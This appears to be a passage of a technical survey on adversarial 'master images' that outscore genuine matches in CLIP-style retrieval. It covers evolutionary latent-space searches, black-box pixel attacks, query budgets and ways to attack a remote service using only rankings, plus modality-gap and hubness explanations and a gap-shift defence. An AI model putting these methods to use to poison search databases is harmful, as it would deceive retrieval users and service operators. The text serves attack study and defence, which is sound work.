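The last term stretches the cloud along the steps of this iteration's better candidates. The term with $p_c$, a second evolution path without the $C^{-1/2}$ factor, stretches it along the direction the mean has been moving. The learning rates $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ set how much of the old matrix each iteration replaces.

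Bontrager and colleagues explain that if two variables are strongly correlated in high-fitness solutions, a learned covariance means they will probably be correlated in new samples too. For example, raising the score might require two neighbouring positions in an image's latent grid to change together, and a round sampling distribution would produce the right combination only by chance. Hansen writes that a learned covariance can cut the number of evaluations by orders of magnitude on problems where some directions matter far more than others.

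### How much of the covariance the search can learn

One batch of 30 candidates contains far too little information to estimate the shape of a cloud in 7,056 dimensions. By Hansen's rule of thumb, even recovering a round cloud's shape to a modest accuracy from a single batch would take four candidates per dimension, or about 28,000. CMA-ES therefore spreads the estimate over many iterations and learns slowly. The default rates are

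$$c_1 = \frac{2}{(d+1.3)^2 + \mu_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad c_\mu = \frac{2\,(\mu_{\text{eff}} - 2 + 1/\mu_{\text{eff}})}{(d+2)^2 + \mu_{\text{eff}}}$$

The learning rates for the rank-one and rank-$\mu$ covariance updates shrink roughly with the square of the dimension. For $d = 7{,}056$ and $\mu_{\text{eff}} \approx 8.6$, they are about $4.0 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$, so each iteration replaces about $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$ of the covariance matrix. Over 18,000 iterations, the updates replace roughly 0.6% of the matrix and leave 99.4% of the weight on the initial identity matrix.

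The same formulas give very different results for smaller latent spaces. *DeepMasterPrints* used 100 numbers, and *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space* (2018) used CMA-ES with only 32 to search a GAN that generates video game levels. The table shows how many iterations each search would take to replace about 63% of the matrix, the usual threshold for a process of this kind, if it followed Hansen's defaults.

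| Search | Latent numbers | Default candidates per iteration | Iterations to replace 63% of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space* | 32 | 14 | 160 |
| Bontrager and colleagues, fingerprints | 100 | 17 | 1,200 |
| Freiberger and colleagues, ImageNet classes | 3,136 | 28 | 680,000 |
| Freiberger and colleagues, paintings | 7,056 | 30 | 3.2 million |

The ImageNet search ran for 50,000 iterations in its smaller space and would have replaced about 7% of the matrix.

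These percentages are order-of-magnitude estimates. Freiberger and colleagues report the population size, the initial step size and the starting vector, and the calculation assumes that they left the learning rates at their defaults. Hansen's current defaults also give negative weights to the worse half of the candidates, which cancels the fading of the old matrix. In that case, the 0.6% measures the size of the accumulated updates relative to the starting matrix, rather than the share of the matrix they have replaced. Hansen describes the default learning rate as rather conservative in high dimensions, but he puts a rate of $\mu_{\text{eff}}/d^{1.5}$ slightly beyond the limit of stability. Even that rate would replace only about 23% of the matrix in 18,000 iterations.

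CMA-ES can learn faster in one important case, when the fitness has a single long axis along which the search should travel. Successive moves of the mean then keep pointing the same way, the path $p_c$ grows long, and the number of evaluations needed to learn the axis grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $d^2$. The painting search evaluated 79 images per latent number, so it may have stretched its cloud along one or a few directions, but the cloud must have stayed almost round in nearly all the others.

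The step size adapts much faster. Its path covers about 660 iterations, so the painting search had time to renew it 27 times. The algorithm must therefore have behaved much like a simple strategy that samples from a round Gaussian and adjusts only its centre and width. This run can have used very little information about how the fitness curves, although CMA-ES in general does use estimates of this second-order information, as Freiberger and colleagues say.

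The success of a nearly round search also suggests that the attacked model's lowest score across the ten captions rises fairly steadily over long distances in the decoder's latent space. If images that outscore genuine paintings on those captions were confined to a narrow, twisted region of that space, such a simple search would be unlikely to reach them. One successful run on one set of captions can't settle this, but it makes it less likely that the attack depends on an unusually clever search.

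### Evolution compared with gradients on BigGAN

Costa and colleagues compared CMA-ES with Adam, a standard gradient descent method. They searched BigGAN's latent space for images to match three descriptions of paintings, such as "A painting of Superman by Van Gogh", so they aimed to illustrate captions, not to fool the model. BigGAN can take a separate input at each of its 15 layers. Each input has 128 numbers for the latent vector and 128 for the class, so the search had to set 3,840 numbers.

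Costa and colleagues gave each method 1,000 evaluations per run and repeated every search 500 times. Adam took 1,000 steps. CMA-ES ran for 100 generations of 10 candidates, with an initial step size of 0.2. A hybrid applied one Adam step to every candidate before the CMA-ES mutation, which doubled the evaluations per generation, so it ran for 50 generations.

For the Superman prompt, Adam reached the highest average cosine similarity, the hybrid came close, and CMA-ES had the lowest. Yet Costa and colleagues thought the CMA-ES images looked better than Adam's, and they conclude that relying on the similarity score alone may harm the results. They judged the images themselves, without independent raters. If their judgement holds up, a stronger optimiser can raise the CLIP score while making the picture worse. We would expect this if part of the gain comes from features that people don't see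 as the caption's content.

They also found the CMA-ES images more varied. To measure this, they projected the images' CLIP embeddings onto a two-dimensional grid and compared the areas each method covered. Adam's images clustered in one region, while those from CMA-ES spread over other parts of the grid. They also compared each method's area with the hybrid's, because they considered the hybrid the best method. The overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.37 for CMA-ES and 0.30 for Adam. Since the overlap measures similarity to the hybrid, the spread on the grid is more direct evidence of variety.

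The settings put CMA-ES at a disadvantage. The search used 10 candidates per generation, but Hansen's rule gives 28 for 3,840 latent numbers. At the default learning rates, 100 generations would change the covariance matrix by about 0.003%, and the step-size path would cover only a small part of its normal span. The search had 0.26 evaluations per latent number, compared with 79 in the painting attack. Each evaluation also gives CMA-ES less information than Adam, because an Adam step uses the derivative with respect to all 3,840 numbers, whereas a CMA-ES evaluation shows only how one candidate ranks among ten.

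The short runs may also explain some of the variety. On a steady slope with a constant step size, the random drift of the mean after 100 generations would be about three times as large as its useful movement. Five hundred runs that drift independently will produce different images even if none of them explores well. Longer runs would show whether the variety, and the preference for the CMA-ES images, persist once the scores catch up. The experiment shows that gradients raise the score much faster within a small budget, but not how the methods compare after half a million images.

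In a later comparison, evolution did better than Adam. *Evolutionary Optimization Trumps Adam Optimization on Embedding Space Exploration* (Neto, Correia and Machado, 2025) tested Adam against a simpler version of CMA-ES on the prompt embedding of Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a fast text-to-image model. The result doesn't contradict Adam's lead on BigGAN, because the search changed the prompt embedding of a diffusion model instead of the input to a GAN. It suggests that Adam's lead depends on the generator and the space being searched.

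### Other search algorithms

Neto and colleagues used separable CMA-ES, which learns a variance for each coordinate but no covariances. For 7,056 latent numbers, it estimates 7,056 variances instead of about 25 million variances and covariances, so it can learn them much faster. It can sample more widely along a coordinate that has little effect on the score, but it can't represent two coordinates that should change together. The painting search had time to learn hardly any covariances, so it would probably have lost little by using the separable version.

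Full CMA-ES also needs time and memory that grow with the square of the dimension $d$. At 7,056 numbers, the matrix alone takes about 400 megabytes in double precision, which is manageable, but ten times as many numbers would need 40 gigabytes. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) searches a latent space for faces that match many different people in a face recognition system. It uses LM-MA-ES, a limited-memory relative of CMA-ES whose time and memory grow as $d \log d$.

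Natural evolution strategies also sample from a Gaussian, but they update its parameters by estimating the gradient of expected fitness with respect to those parameters, which doesn't require derivatives of the model. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) notes that the full version, xNES, works much like CMA-ES, while the separable version, sNES, is better suited to high-dimensional problems. The choice between CMA-ES and natural evolution strategies therefore matters less here than the choice between a full and a separable distribution.

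Genetic algorithms are more useful when the input isn't a plain vector of real numbers. In the general loop that Dong and colleagues describe, the algorithm selects parents by fitness, creates offspring through mutation and recombination, and chooses the next population from parents and offspring together. Good candidates can therefore survive for many generations, unlike in CMA-ES. Mutation and recombination can work on words, yes-or-no entries or whole programs if someone defines suitable operations. BigGAN's 1,000 class entries, for example, don't suit a Gaussian. Costa and colleagues avoided this problem by using BigGAN's own embedding, which turns the class entries into 128 continuous numbers. Genetic algorithms can also handle several objectives without combining them into one number, as CLIP-GLaSS did with the CLIP score and the discriminator's loss.

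An attacker who needs to limit queries can train a second model during the search to predict the fitness of new candidates, and send only the most promising ones to the real system. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* describes several such surrogates, including ACM-ES, which predicts the ranking of candidates rather than their exact fitness. CMA-ES uses only the ranking in its update. An attacker who has the model's weights can also combine evolution with gradient steps, as in the hybrid on BigGAN, which came close to Adam's scores while covering a wider range of images.

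## What latent-space searches have achieved

Freiberger and colleagues published their attack in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They tested the evolutionary search on captions naming famous paintings and on ImageNet class labels.

### Ten famous paintings

Freiberger and colleagues chose famous paintings because the model had probably seen them in training and would score them high on their own captions. The paintings also look distinctive, so none should do well on another's caption. The target was ViT-L/14@336px, a version of OpenAI's CLIP that takes images of 336 × 336 pixels. They evolved one image for all ten captions, and the model gave these scores:

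| Caption names | Genuine painting | Evolved image |
|---|---|---|
| "Mona Lisa" | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| "The Last Supper" | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| "The Starry Night" | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| "The Scream" | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| "Guernica" | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| "The Kiss" | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| "Girl with a Pearl Earring" | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| "The Birth of Venus" | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| "Las Meninas" | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "Creation of Adam" | 0.27 | 0.33 |

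Freiberger and colleagues write that all their fooling images score above 0.33 and beat every painting, but the evolved image scores 0.32 on "The Kiss" and only ties with the painting on "Las Meninas." Both scores in the tie are rounded, so it may be a narrow win or a narrow loss. On the other nine captions, the evolved image wins by 0.04 to 0.06.

These margins are small, but the search probably raised the lowest score by about 0.2, since it started from noise and a random noise image scores only 0.12 to 0.18 on the same captions.

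The test includes only one picture of each painting. A real image collection might hold dozens of photographs of the "Mona Lisa", and some could score higher than the one in the test. ImageNet is a harder test because each class has many genuine images.

### From 25 to 100 ImageNet classes

For the ImageNet task, Freiberger and colleagues picked 25 classes at random and evolved a single image to match all 25 labels. They attacked the standard ViT-L/14 model (224 × 224 pixel input) and compared the result with ImageNet's real validation images, 50 per class.

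The share of outperformed images is the percentage of genuine images of the targeted classes that score below the fooling image on their own label. The evolved image reached 97.92%, outscoring 1,224 of the 1,250 genuine images in the 25 classes. In most classes it outscored all 50 genuine images. If someone added it to a collection of these images and searched for each label in turn, on average about one genuine image of the right class would rank above it in each search.

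The image mostly scores around 0.30 on the 25 unrelated labels that the search targeted, about what a well-matched photograph gets. It outscores many genuine images, which score lower than this on their own labels. It also scores fairly high on many labels that the search did not target.

Freiberger and colleagues repeated the search for 50, 75 and 100 random classes. The average score on the targeted labels fell at 50 classes, rose slightly at 75 and fell slightly again at 100. They attribute the stability to overlap in meaning between labels, since an image that already matches some dog breeds needs little change to match another.

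That could explain why the score falls so little, but it doesn't easily explain a rise. If the larger set of classes contains the smaller one, the best achievable minimum score can only stay the same or fall, but the average can rise, for instance if the added labels are easy. The dip at 50 classes also appears for the two gradient-based attacks, which suggests the choice of classes caused it more than bad luck in one evolutionary run. There is only one evolved image for each number of classes, so these small changes don't establish a trend. The average also doesn't show the score of the weakest label, which the search tries to improve.

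### How far these results reach

The evidence for evolutionary search comes from a handful of images. Freiberger and colleagues varied the random seed only for a gradient-based attack, with ten images for each number of classes, so nobody knows how often an evolutionary run fails or how much its results vary. They report no human study, so their claim that people see nothing of the captions in the images is their own judgement, although readers can check it against the examples in the paper.

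The two models are versions of the same ViT-L/14 design. Freiberger and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks on the newer image-text models BLIP and SigLIP. Those attacks suggest that fooling images exist for these models, but an evolutionary search without gradients might not find them.

No one appears to have published an evolutionary latent-space attack on SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, or on another current encoder. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reuse both the paintings and the ImageNet classes, but with the same two CLIP models and their own gradient method. They describe the evolutionary scores in their comparison as "reproduced based on" the original work, so these scores are at best weak independent confirmation.

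### Black-box searches without a generator

The closest recent extension, *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), drops the generator. It starts with a blank white image, picks one colour value of one pixel at random and replaces it with a random value. It keeps the change if the score for the target caption rises, and repeats this 50,000 times. The finished image looks like a white canvas with scattered coloured dots, and differs from the blank one in about 440 of its 150,528 colour values.

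One study attacked OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and made a separate image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, with five random seeds. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, the average score on the target caption rose from 0.18 for the blank canvas to 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real images of the class. The target was the image's best match among all 1,000 captions in 94.1% of cases with ViT-B/16 and 91.3% with ViT-B/32.

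These percentages can't be compared directly with the 97.92% for the evolved ImageNet image, because they come from ranking captions for one image, as in classification. The right caption could rank first for a dotted canvas even if the best photographs of that class match the caption better. But the experiment covers far more cases than the evolutionary one and shows that black-box fooling of a CLIP-style model works reliably for single captions.

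Evolutionary search over raw pixels can fool image classifiers even in 150,528 dimensions, which weakens the case for a generator. Nguyen and colleagues had little success with this approach against AlexNet, but a rerun of their method suggests that they stopped too early. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) got a median confidence of 25.89% with the original budget of 8,000 queries per class, close to the original result. With a larger population and 50,000 queries per class, the median reached 99.91%. The longer search also reached 79.51% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 99.49% on a ViT-B/16 classifier.

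An attacker who wants to fool a model on one caption may not need a generator at all. No one has tested whether pixel changes chosen one at a time could also produce a master image. The search would have to raise the lowest score across captions, and a change that helps one caption may hurt another. The starting image also matters. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the white canvas in *SPOOK* with dense random noise, the attack almost stopped working. The decoder search started from a random vector and still succeeded, perhaps because each latent number changes a whole patch of the image.

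### GAN images that classifiers mislabel

In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Sergio Nesmachnow and Jamal Toutouh combined evolutionary algorithms with GANs to attack ordinary classifiers. Their GANs are conditional, so they take a class label along with the latent vector. The search keeps the label fixed, for example at "airplane", and looks for latent vectors whose images the classifier mislabels. The image should still look like an airplane to people, which makes it closer to an adversarial example than to a meaningless fooling image.

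For MNIST's handwritten digits, the generator takes 100 latent numbers, and the classifier is a simple network with over 99% accuracy. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the generator takes 80 latent numbers, and the classifier is a ResNet with 94.4% accuracy. Nesmachnow and Toutouh used a genetic algorithm with two fitness functions. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the classifier's highest and second-highest probabilities and $p_k$ is the probability of the intended label, the functions are

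$$F_1(z) = 1 - p_1, \qquad F_2(z) = \big[1 - (p_1 - p_2)\big] + \big[1 - p_k\big]$$

$F_1$ is high when the classifier gives no label a high probability. $F_2$ is high when the top two labels are nearly tied and the intended label has a low probability. It reaches its maximum of 2 when two wrong labels get 50% each.

They ran each search 30 times per class and saved every image. With $F_1$, the classifier mislabelled 24% of the digit images and 58% of the CIFAR-10 images. With $F_2$, it mislabelled 35% and 75%. These are percentages of all the images generated, not of runs that succeeded. Images from one run tend to be similar, so a single weakness in the classifier can add thousands of successes to the total.

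The classifier also made many of these mistakes with low confidence. Among the mislabelled airplanes found with $F_1$, only 27% had a wrong label with a probability above one half, compared with 74% for $F_2$. Neither function directly rewards a confident wrong answer, but $F_2$ scores one higher than a confident right answer. If the top two probabilities are 95% and 5%, $F_2$ is at least 1.05 when the top label is wrong and 0.15 when it is right. With $F_2$, the search found 103,491 airplane images that the classifier assigned to another class with a probability above 90%.

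Nesmachnow and Toutouh also tested a local search that mutates one latent vector at a time and restarts when it gets stuck. With the same number of evaluations and $F_2$ as the fitness, this much simpler method found 78% as many successful digits and 73% as many successful CIFAR-10 images as the evolutionary search. They don't report how often the classifiers mislabel random images from these generators, so it is hard to tell how many of the errors either search added.

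A bigger doubt is whether the images' true labels are correct. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all the generated images, but they describe no human study, and the searches produced millions of images. Most of the confidently mislabelled 3s were classified as 9s. If the search distorted some of those digits until they looked like 9s, the classifier labelled them correctly. A master image avoids part of this problem, since no ordinary picture could match 25 unrelated labels.

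### What access the search needs

An attacker needs a score for every image and caption, or the embeddings to compute it. To find an image's lowest score, the search must also compare its scores across captions. A search engine that only returns ranked results doesn't allow this. It can show that image A ranks above image B for "The Scream", but not whether A scores lower on "The Scream" than on "Guernica".

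With a single caption, the attacker would in principle need only the order in which the search engine ranks the candidate images, not their scores, because CMA-ES uses only the candidates' ranks. The attacker could get this order by uploading the whole batch to the search engine and searching for the caption. With several captions, the attacker could use each candidate's worst rank across them as its fitness, instead of its lowest score. Freiberger and colleagues tested neither variant.

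The scores also need enough decimal places. If the painting search raised its lowest score by 0.2 over 18,000 iterations, the average gain per iteration was about 0.00001. A service that rounded scores to two decimals would leave many candidates tied.

An embedding service is more convenient than one that charges for every score, because the attacker needs only one request per candidate image, no matter how many captions the search targets.

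### What the search costs in queries

Research on classifiers distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the model's output probabilities, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. Scores carry more information, and *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a score-based attack that needs few queries. It converts a real photograph to a diffusion model's noise and uses the classifier's probabilities to adjust the latent vector at each denoising step. With 720 queries per image, it cut the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%. On ResNet-50, it also did better than a decision-based latent search with ten times as many queries. According to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), label-only attacks generally need 10,000 to 50,000 queries to force a specific wrong label.

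| Attack | Goal for one image | Images submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, altered photographs | Any wrong label | 720 |
| Nesmachnow and Toutouh, CIFAR-10 | Wrong or uncertain label | About 13,000 per run |
| Gupta and colleagues, dotted canvases | One caption | 50,000 |
| Freiberger and colleagues, paintings | Ten captions | 558,000 |
| Freiberger and colleagues, ImageNet | 25 captions | 1.4 million |

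The goals differ too much for this table to rank the algorithms. An attack on a photograph can stop as soon as the classifier ranks any of the 999 wrong labels first, while a master image has to score higher than genuine pictures on every targeted caption. Per caption, the master images take about as many queries as the dotted canvases. Ten canvases would take 500,000 queries and 25 would take 1.25 million. With a master image, though, the attacker has to place only one file in the database.

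The figures for evolutionary search are the lengths of the full runs. Freiberger and colleagues report only the final scores, so their images may have started to outscore the genuine ones much earlier.

Hundreds of thousands of queries are practical on local hardware. Gupta and colleagues ran 50 million for their ImageNet canvases in 2.4 hours on one Nvidia H200 graphics card, although they used a smaller encoder and didn't have to decode latent vectors. But someone who can run the model locally usually has its weights and could use gradients instead. Black-box search is most useful against a remote service, where the number of queries matters more. At one image per second, the painting search would take six and a half days and the ImageNet search 16 days. The provider could also notice the traffic or cap it.

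A better starting point might shorten the search. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* started a decision-based attack on ResNet-50 from a perturbation prepared in advance, which cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half the attacks succeeded within 12 queries. In the same way, an attacker could evolve a master image on a local CLIP-style model and then refine it on the remote one. How many queries this would save depends on how well the image transfers. Gupta and colleagues' dotted canvases transferred badly. Those made for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 hit their target on ViT-B/32 only 1.1% of the time.

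## Why one image can outscore the true matches

A master image has to score about 0.3 or more on largely unrelated captions. This is possible because the embeddings of captions on different subjects still point in partly the same direction, and because genuine images score so low on their own captions that an image moderately close to all the captions can beat them.

### The direction that captions share

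Scale the embeddings of $n$ captions to length 1 and call them $t_1, \dots, t_n$. Their mean is $m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i$, and its direction is $u = m/\|m\|$. An image whose embedding points along $u$ has an average score of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} t_i \cdot u = m \cdot u = \|m\|.$$

No other direction gives a higher average. The squared length of the mean is the average of all the pairwise cosines:

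$$\|m\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} t_i \cdot t_j = \frac{1}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the average cosine between two different captions, and the $1/n$ comes from comparing each caption with itself. With many captions that term is negligible, so the best average score is close to $\sqrt{\rho}$. The square root of a small cosine is much larger than the cosine itself, so captions that barely resemble one another can all be fairly close to their common centre.

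In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured the relevant averages for ImageBind, an encoder that embeds text, images, audio and three other kinds of input in one space.

| What the cosine compares | Average |
|---|---|
| Two texts | 0.219 |
| Two images | 0.292 |
| An image and texts in general | 0.014 |
| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The centre of the texts and each text | 0.454 |
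| An image optimised towards that centre and each text | 0.392 |

The formula predicts a score of $\sqrt{0.219} \approx 0.47$ for the centre, close to the reported 0.454. The optimised image doesn't quite reach the centre, but it scores 0.392, well above the 0.311 that genuine images get on their own captions.

An image's average score on the texts is $\|m\|$ times its cosine with $u$, the direction of the texts' centre, so the optimised image has a cosine of about 0.86 with $u$, an angle of 30 degrees. It would still beat the average true match at any angle under 47 degrees. The typical photograph is at 88 degrees, almost perpendicular to $u$.

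These are averages, so the image can lead by 0.08 overall and still score below the true match for some captions. This can happen when a caption lies unusually far from the centre or has a photograph that fits it unusually well.

The limit given by the formula also depends on the number of captions. If ten captions were all perpendicular, one image could still score $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ on each, about as much as a good genuine match. With 25 such captions the limit would be 0.20, and with 100 it would be 0.10. One image can therefore score well on a large set only if the captions overlap, but a little overlap is enough. With ImageBind's overlap of 0.219, the limit falls only from 0.50 for 25 captions to 0.48 for 100. This may help explain, along with the related labels that Freiberger and colleagues mention, why the scores of the ImageNet master images changed so little between 25 and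 100 classes.

CLIP's captions seem even more concentrated. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared 5,000 captions from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and found an average cosine of 0.51 between them. That puts the limit at about 0.71. The gradient-made painting image, at 0.54 to 0.55, and the best image by Chen and colleagues, which averages nearly 0.66, are both below it. The evolved painting image scores about 0.33, so its search probably stopped far short of the limit.

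### The average and the minimum

Maximising the average score leads to $u$, while maximising the lowest score, as Freiberger and colleagues do, leads to the centre of the smallest circular cap on the sphere containing all the captions. These two points differ when some captions are near duplicates.

Suppose two captions have the same embedding $a$ and a third has an embedding $b$ perpendicular to it. The average of the three embeddings points along $2a + b$, and an image in that direction scores 0.89, 0.89 and 0.45. The direction that maximizes the lowest score is $a + b$, which scores 0.71 on all three captions. Its average score is slightly lower, at 0.71 compared with 0.75. Maximizing the lowest score in effect gives the third caption as much weight as the two duplicates together.

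Zhang and colleagues aim at the average because they want their image to match queries they have never seen, and a minimum over thousands of captions would depend on a few odd ones. The average also gives them a single target vector, which they can estimate from a small sample. At a pairwise cosine of 0.219, the centre of 100 captions should have a cosine of about 0.46 with captions outside the sample, almost as high as the centre of all the captions would have.

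Chen and colleagues also maximise the average score, but subtract a penalty for variance. Unlike using the minimum, this also pushes down unusually high scores.

### The modality gap

The centre of the captions would be an excellent place for an image, yet the modality gap keeps photographs away from it. Liang and colleagues, who gave the gap its name, measured it as the difference between the centres of the image and text embeddings:

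$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of matching images and captions, scaled to length 1. In CLIP the gap has a length of 0.82. ImageBind's averages imply a gap of about 0.69.

The gap limits how well true pairs can match, but it only partly explains scores of 0.3. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, and its average over all true pairs is at least $\|\Delta\|^2$, the squared size of the gap. The average true score is therefore at most $1 - \|\Delta\|^2/2$, which is 0.66 for a gap of 0.82. If true pairs average 0.3, the gap accounts for about half of the average squared distance between an image and its caption, and the rest comes from mismatch within individual pairs.

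Researchers disagree about where the gap comes from. Liang and colleagues begin their explanation with the untrained networks. A randomly initialised encoder maps everything into a narrow cone, and two embeddings from an untrained ResNet have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders produce two different cones, and training then keeps them apart. To separate the effects of initialisation and training, they trained one small CLIP model normally and another whose gap they had almost removed at the start. The first gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 and the second from 0.04 to 0.75, so the training loss can open a gap by itself. Fine-tuning CLIP with the scale factor $\alpha$ at 10 or 1, instead of 100, closed the gap or greatly reduced it.

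*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the modality gap to contrastive training itself, because the gap remained even in an idealised setting without the other proposed causes. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attribute it instead to missing information in the captions. A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder can't predict which details the caption will include. They tested this with images of digits that varied in thickness, colour and other attributes, changing only how many attributes the captions named. The gap shrank as the captions named more attributes, and when they named all of them, training closed even a large initial gap. Cutting the captions of 12 million real image-text pairs to a half or a quarter of their length made the gap larger.

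*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains why training leaves the starting cones apart. Early in training, the loss flattens each cloud of embeddings along the direction of the gap. Once all images share one position along that direction and all texts share another, the attraction and repulsion along it cancel, and training aligns the clouds only in the other directions. This leaves a constant gap at right angles to the differences within each cloud. The proof assumes that the model already matches images and texts nearly one to one, which may be why it doesn't cover Schrodi and colleagues' digits, where the gap did close. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that most earlier explanations rely on numerical examples with few data pairs.

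The cause of the gap between image and text embeddings matters for fooling images. If incomplete captions produce both the gap and the low scores of true pairs, the gap is partly a symptom of those captions, and moving the two sets of embeddings together afterwards would not give the image encoder the information it lacked.

### Can only unnatural images cross it?

Freiberger and colleagues hypothesize that the gap limits the scores of natural images but not unnatural ones. Besides the scores, they offer two observations from images they made by changing a photograph with gradients. The attack gave poor results when they limited the change to 10 or less on the 0 to 255 scale, but worked at 15. One finished image's embedding had a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with the original photograph's, although the two look much the same to people. They conclude that the finished image's embedding has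 left the region of natural images.

The cosine of 0.29 between the altered image and its original is weaker evidence than it seems that the altered image lies outside the region of natural images. Liang and colleagues found that pairs of COCO photographs have an average cosine of 0.47 in CLIP, so the altered image is less similar to its original than two random photographs usually are to each other. But the lowest cosine between those photographs was 0.05, so an image with a cosine of 0.29 to one photograph may still be close to others. Showing that it lies outside the region would require comparing it with many natural images.

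The scores are better evidence for the gradient-made images, which reach at least 0.45 on captions whose genuine paintings never exceed 0.33. Apart from its 0.38 on the "Mona Lisa", the evolved painting image gets only scores that a real painting could get, but no ordinary picture scores that high on all ten captions.

### Moving images and texts closer together

If the gap makes the attack possible, shrinking it should make the attack harder. Freiberger and colleagues tested this on ViT-L/14 with a method from Liang and colleagues, who had used it to study the gap rather than to defend a model. They computed the centres from ImageNet's training images and labels and moved every embedding along the line between them:

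$$x' = x - \lambda\Delta, \qquad y' = y + \lambda\Delta$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, each side moves a quarter of the way towards the other, which halves the distance between the centres. This value was chosen to keep the model's accuracy as close to the original as possible.

Their paper uses $f$ for the text encoder and $g$ for the image encoder, but then defines the gap as $\bar{f} - \bar{g}$, where $\bar{f}$ is the centre of the image embeddings and $\bar{g}$ is the centre of the text embeddings. A reader who keeps the earlier meanings of $f$ and $g$ would move the two sets of embeddings apart. The definition of $\Delta$ above follows Liang and colleagues and brings them together.

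The table gives the share of outperformed images for 25 ImageNet classes. "Old" images come from searches on the original model and "new" ones from searches on the shifted model.

| Search method | Old image, original model | Old image, shifted model | New image, original model | New image, shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | 97.92% | 1.28% | 48.56% | 38.64% |
| Gradients, from a random image | 99.92% | 3.2% | 76.64% | 63.2% |
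| Gradients, near a photograph | 99.76% | 1.92% | 52.88% | 44.64% |

After the shift, the old evolved image outscores only 16 of the 1,250 genuine images. An attacker who knows about the shift and searches again does much better, but still worse than before. On average, 31 of the 50 genuine images in a class would rank above the new evolved image, compared with about one for the old image on the original model. The shift is therefore a useful defence against existing fooling images, but only a partial one against an attacker who adapts. The image produced by gradient search from a random image still outscores more than 60% of genuine images.

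### Why the old images fail and new ones partly succeed

Rough arithmetic with average cosines reproduces this pattern. The shift raises the average dot product of a true pair by $\lambda(1-\lambda)\|\Delta\|^2$, and scaling the shorter vectors back to length 1 raises the cosine further. The shift also weakens the captions' common centre, because part of it now cancels against the images' centre. The next table compares the average true match with the highest average score any single image could get. The CLIP figures combine averages from Liang and colleagues with an assumed 0.30 for true pairs, and the ImageBind figures use averages from Zhang and colleagues.

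| Shift $\lambda$ | CLIP: true pairs | CLIP: best single image | ImageBind: true pairs | ImageBind: best single image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 (gap halved) | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (gap closed) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

An old fooling image doesn't gain from the shift. If it scores 0.30 on the captions and has nothing in common with the average photograph, the shift moves it away from the captions and lowers its score to about 0.27. Even a gradient-made image at 0.54 would drop to 0.42, below the new average of 0.49 for true pairs. A new search can still find an image that scores above that average, because CLIP's limit is 0.66, but the margin has shrunk from 0.41 to 0.17.

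These estimates treat every vector as average and use COCO captions, while the experiment used ImageNet labels, so only the general pattern is meaningful. They suggest that one image could slightly outscore CLIP's true matches on average even with the gap fully closed. In ImageBind, whose texts are less concentrated, halving the gap might be enough to prevent this. Freiberger and colleagues did not test ImageBind.

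### Gap, hubness or sensitivity

The gap is one of three explanations for master images. Another is hubness, the tendency of a few items in a high-dimensional space to be among the nearest neighbours of very many queries. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) traces it to centrality, because an item near the centre of the data is closer than usual to everything else. *Balance Act* (2023) proves that in symmetric distributions, points closer to the mean are more likely to be hubs. On this view, a master image is a hub that someone made deliberately by placing an image at the centre of the captions.

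Hubness explains well where a master image should go, but not why it wins by so much. Zhang and colleagues found that their optimised images took first place far less often when the queries were images than when they were texts. If concentration were all that mattered, the opposite would be true, because two images in ImageBind are more alike on average than two texts, and an image at the centre of the others could have an average similarity of $\sqrt{0.292} \approx 0.54$ with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that image queries are harder to win because embeddings cluster by type, so a similarity high enough to win a text query is often too low to win an image query. The two tests used different datasets, which may account for some of the difference.

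The gap also explains why natural hubs are weak. Nearly all photographs are far from the centre of the captions, so none gains much from its position. With ImageBind, the strongest natural hub among 5,000 COCO photographs ranked first for 102 of 25,000 captions, while an optimised image ranked first for more than 21,000.

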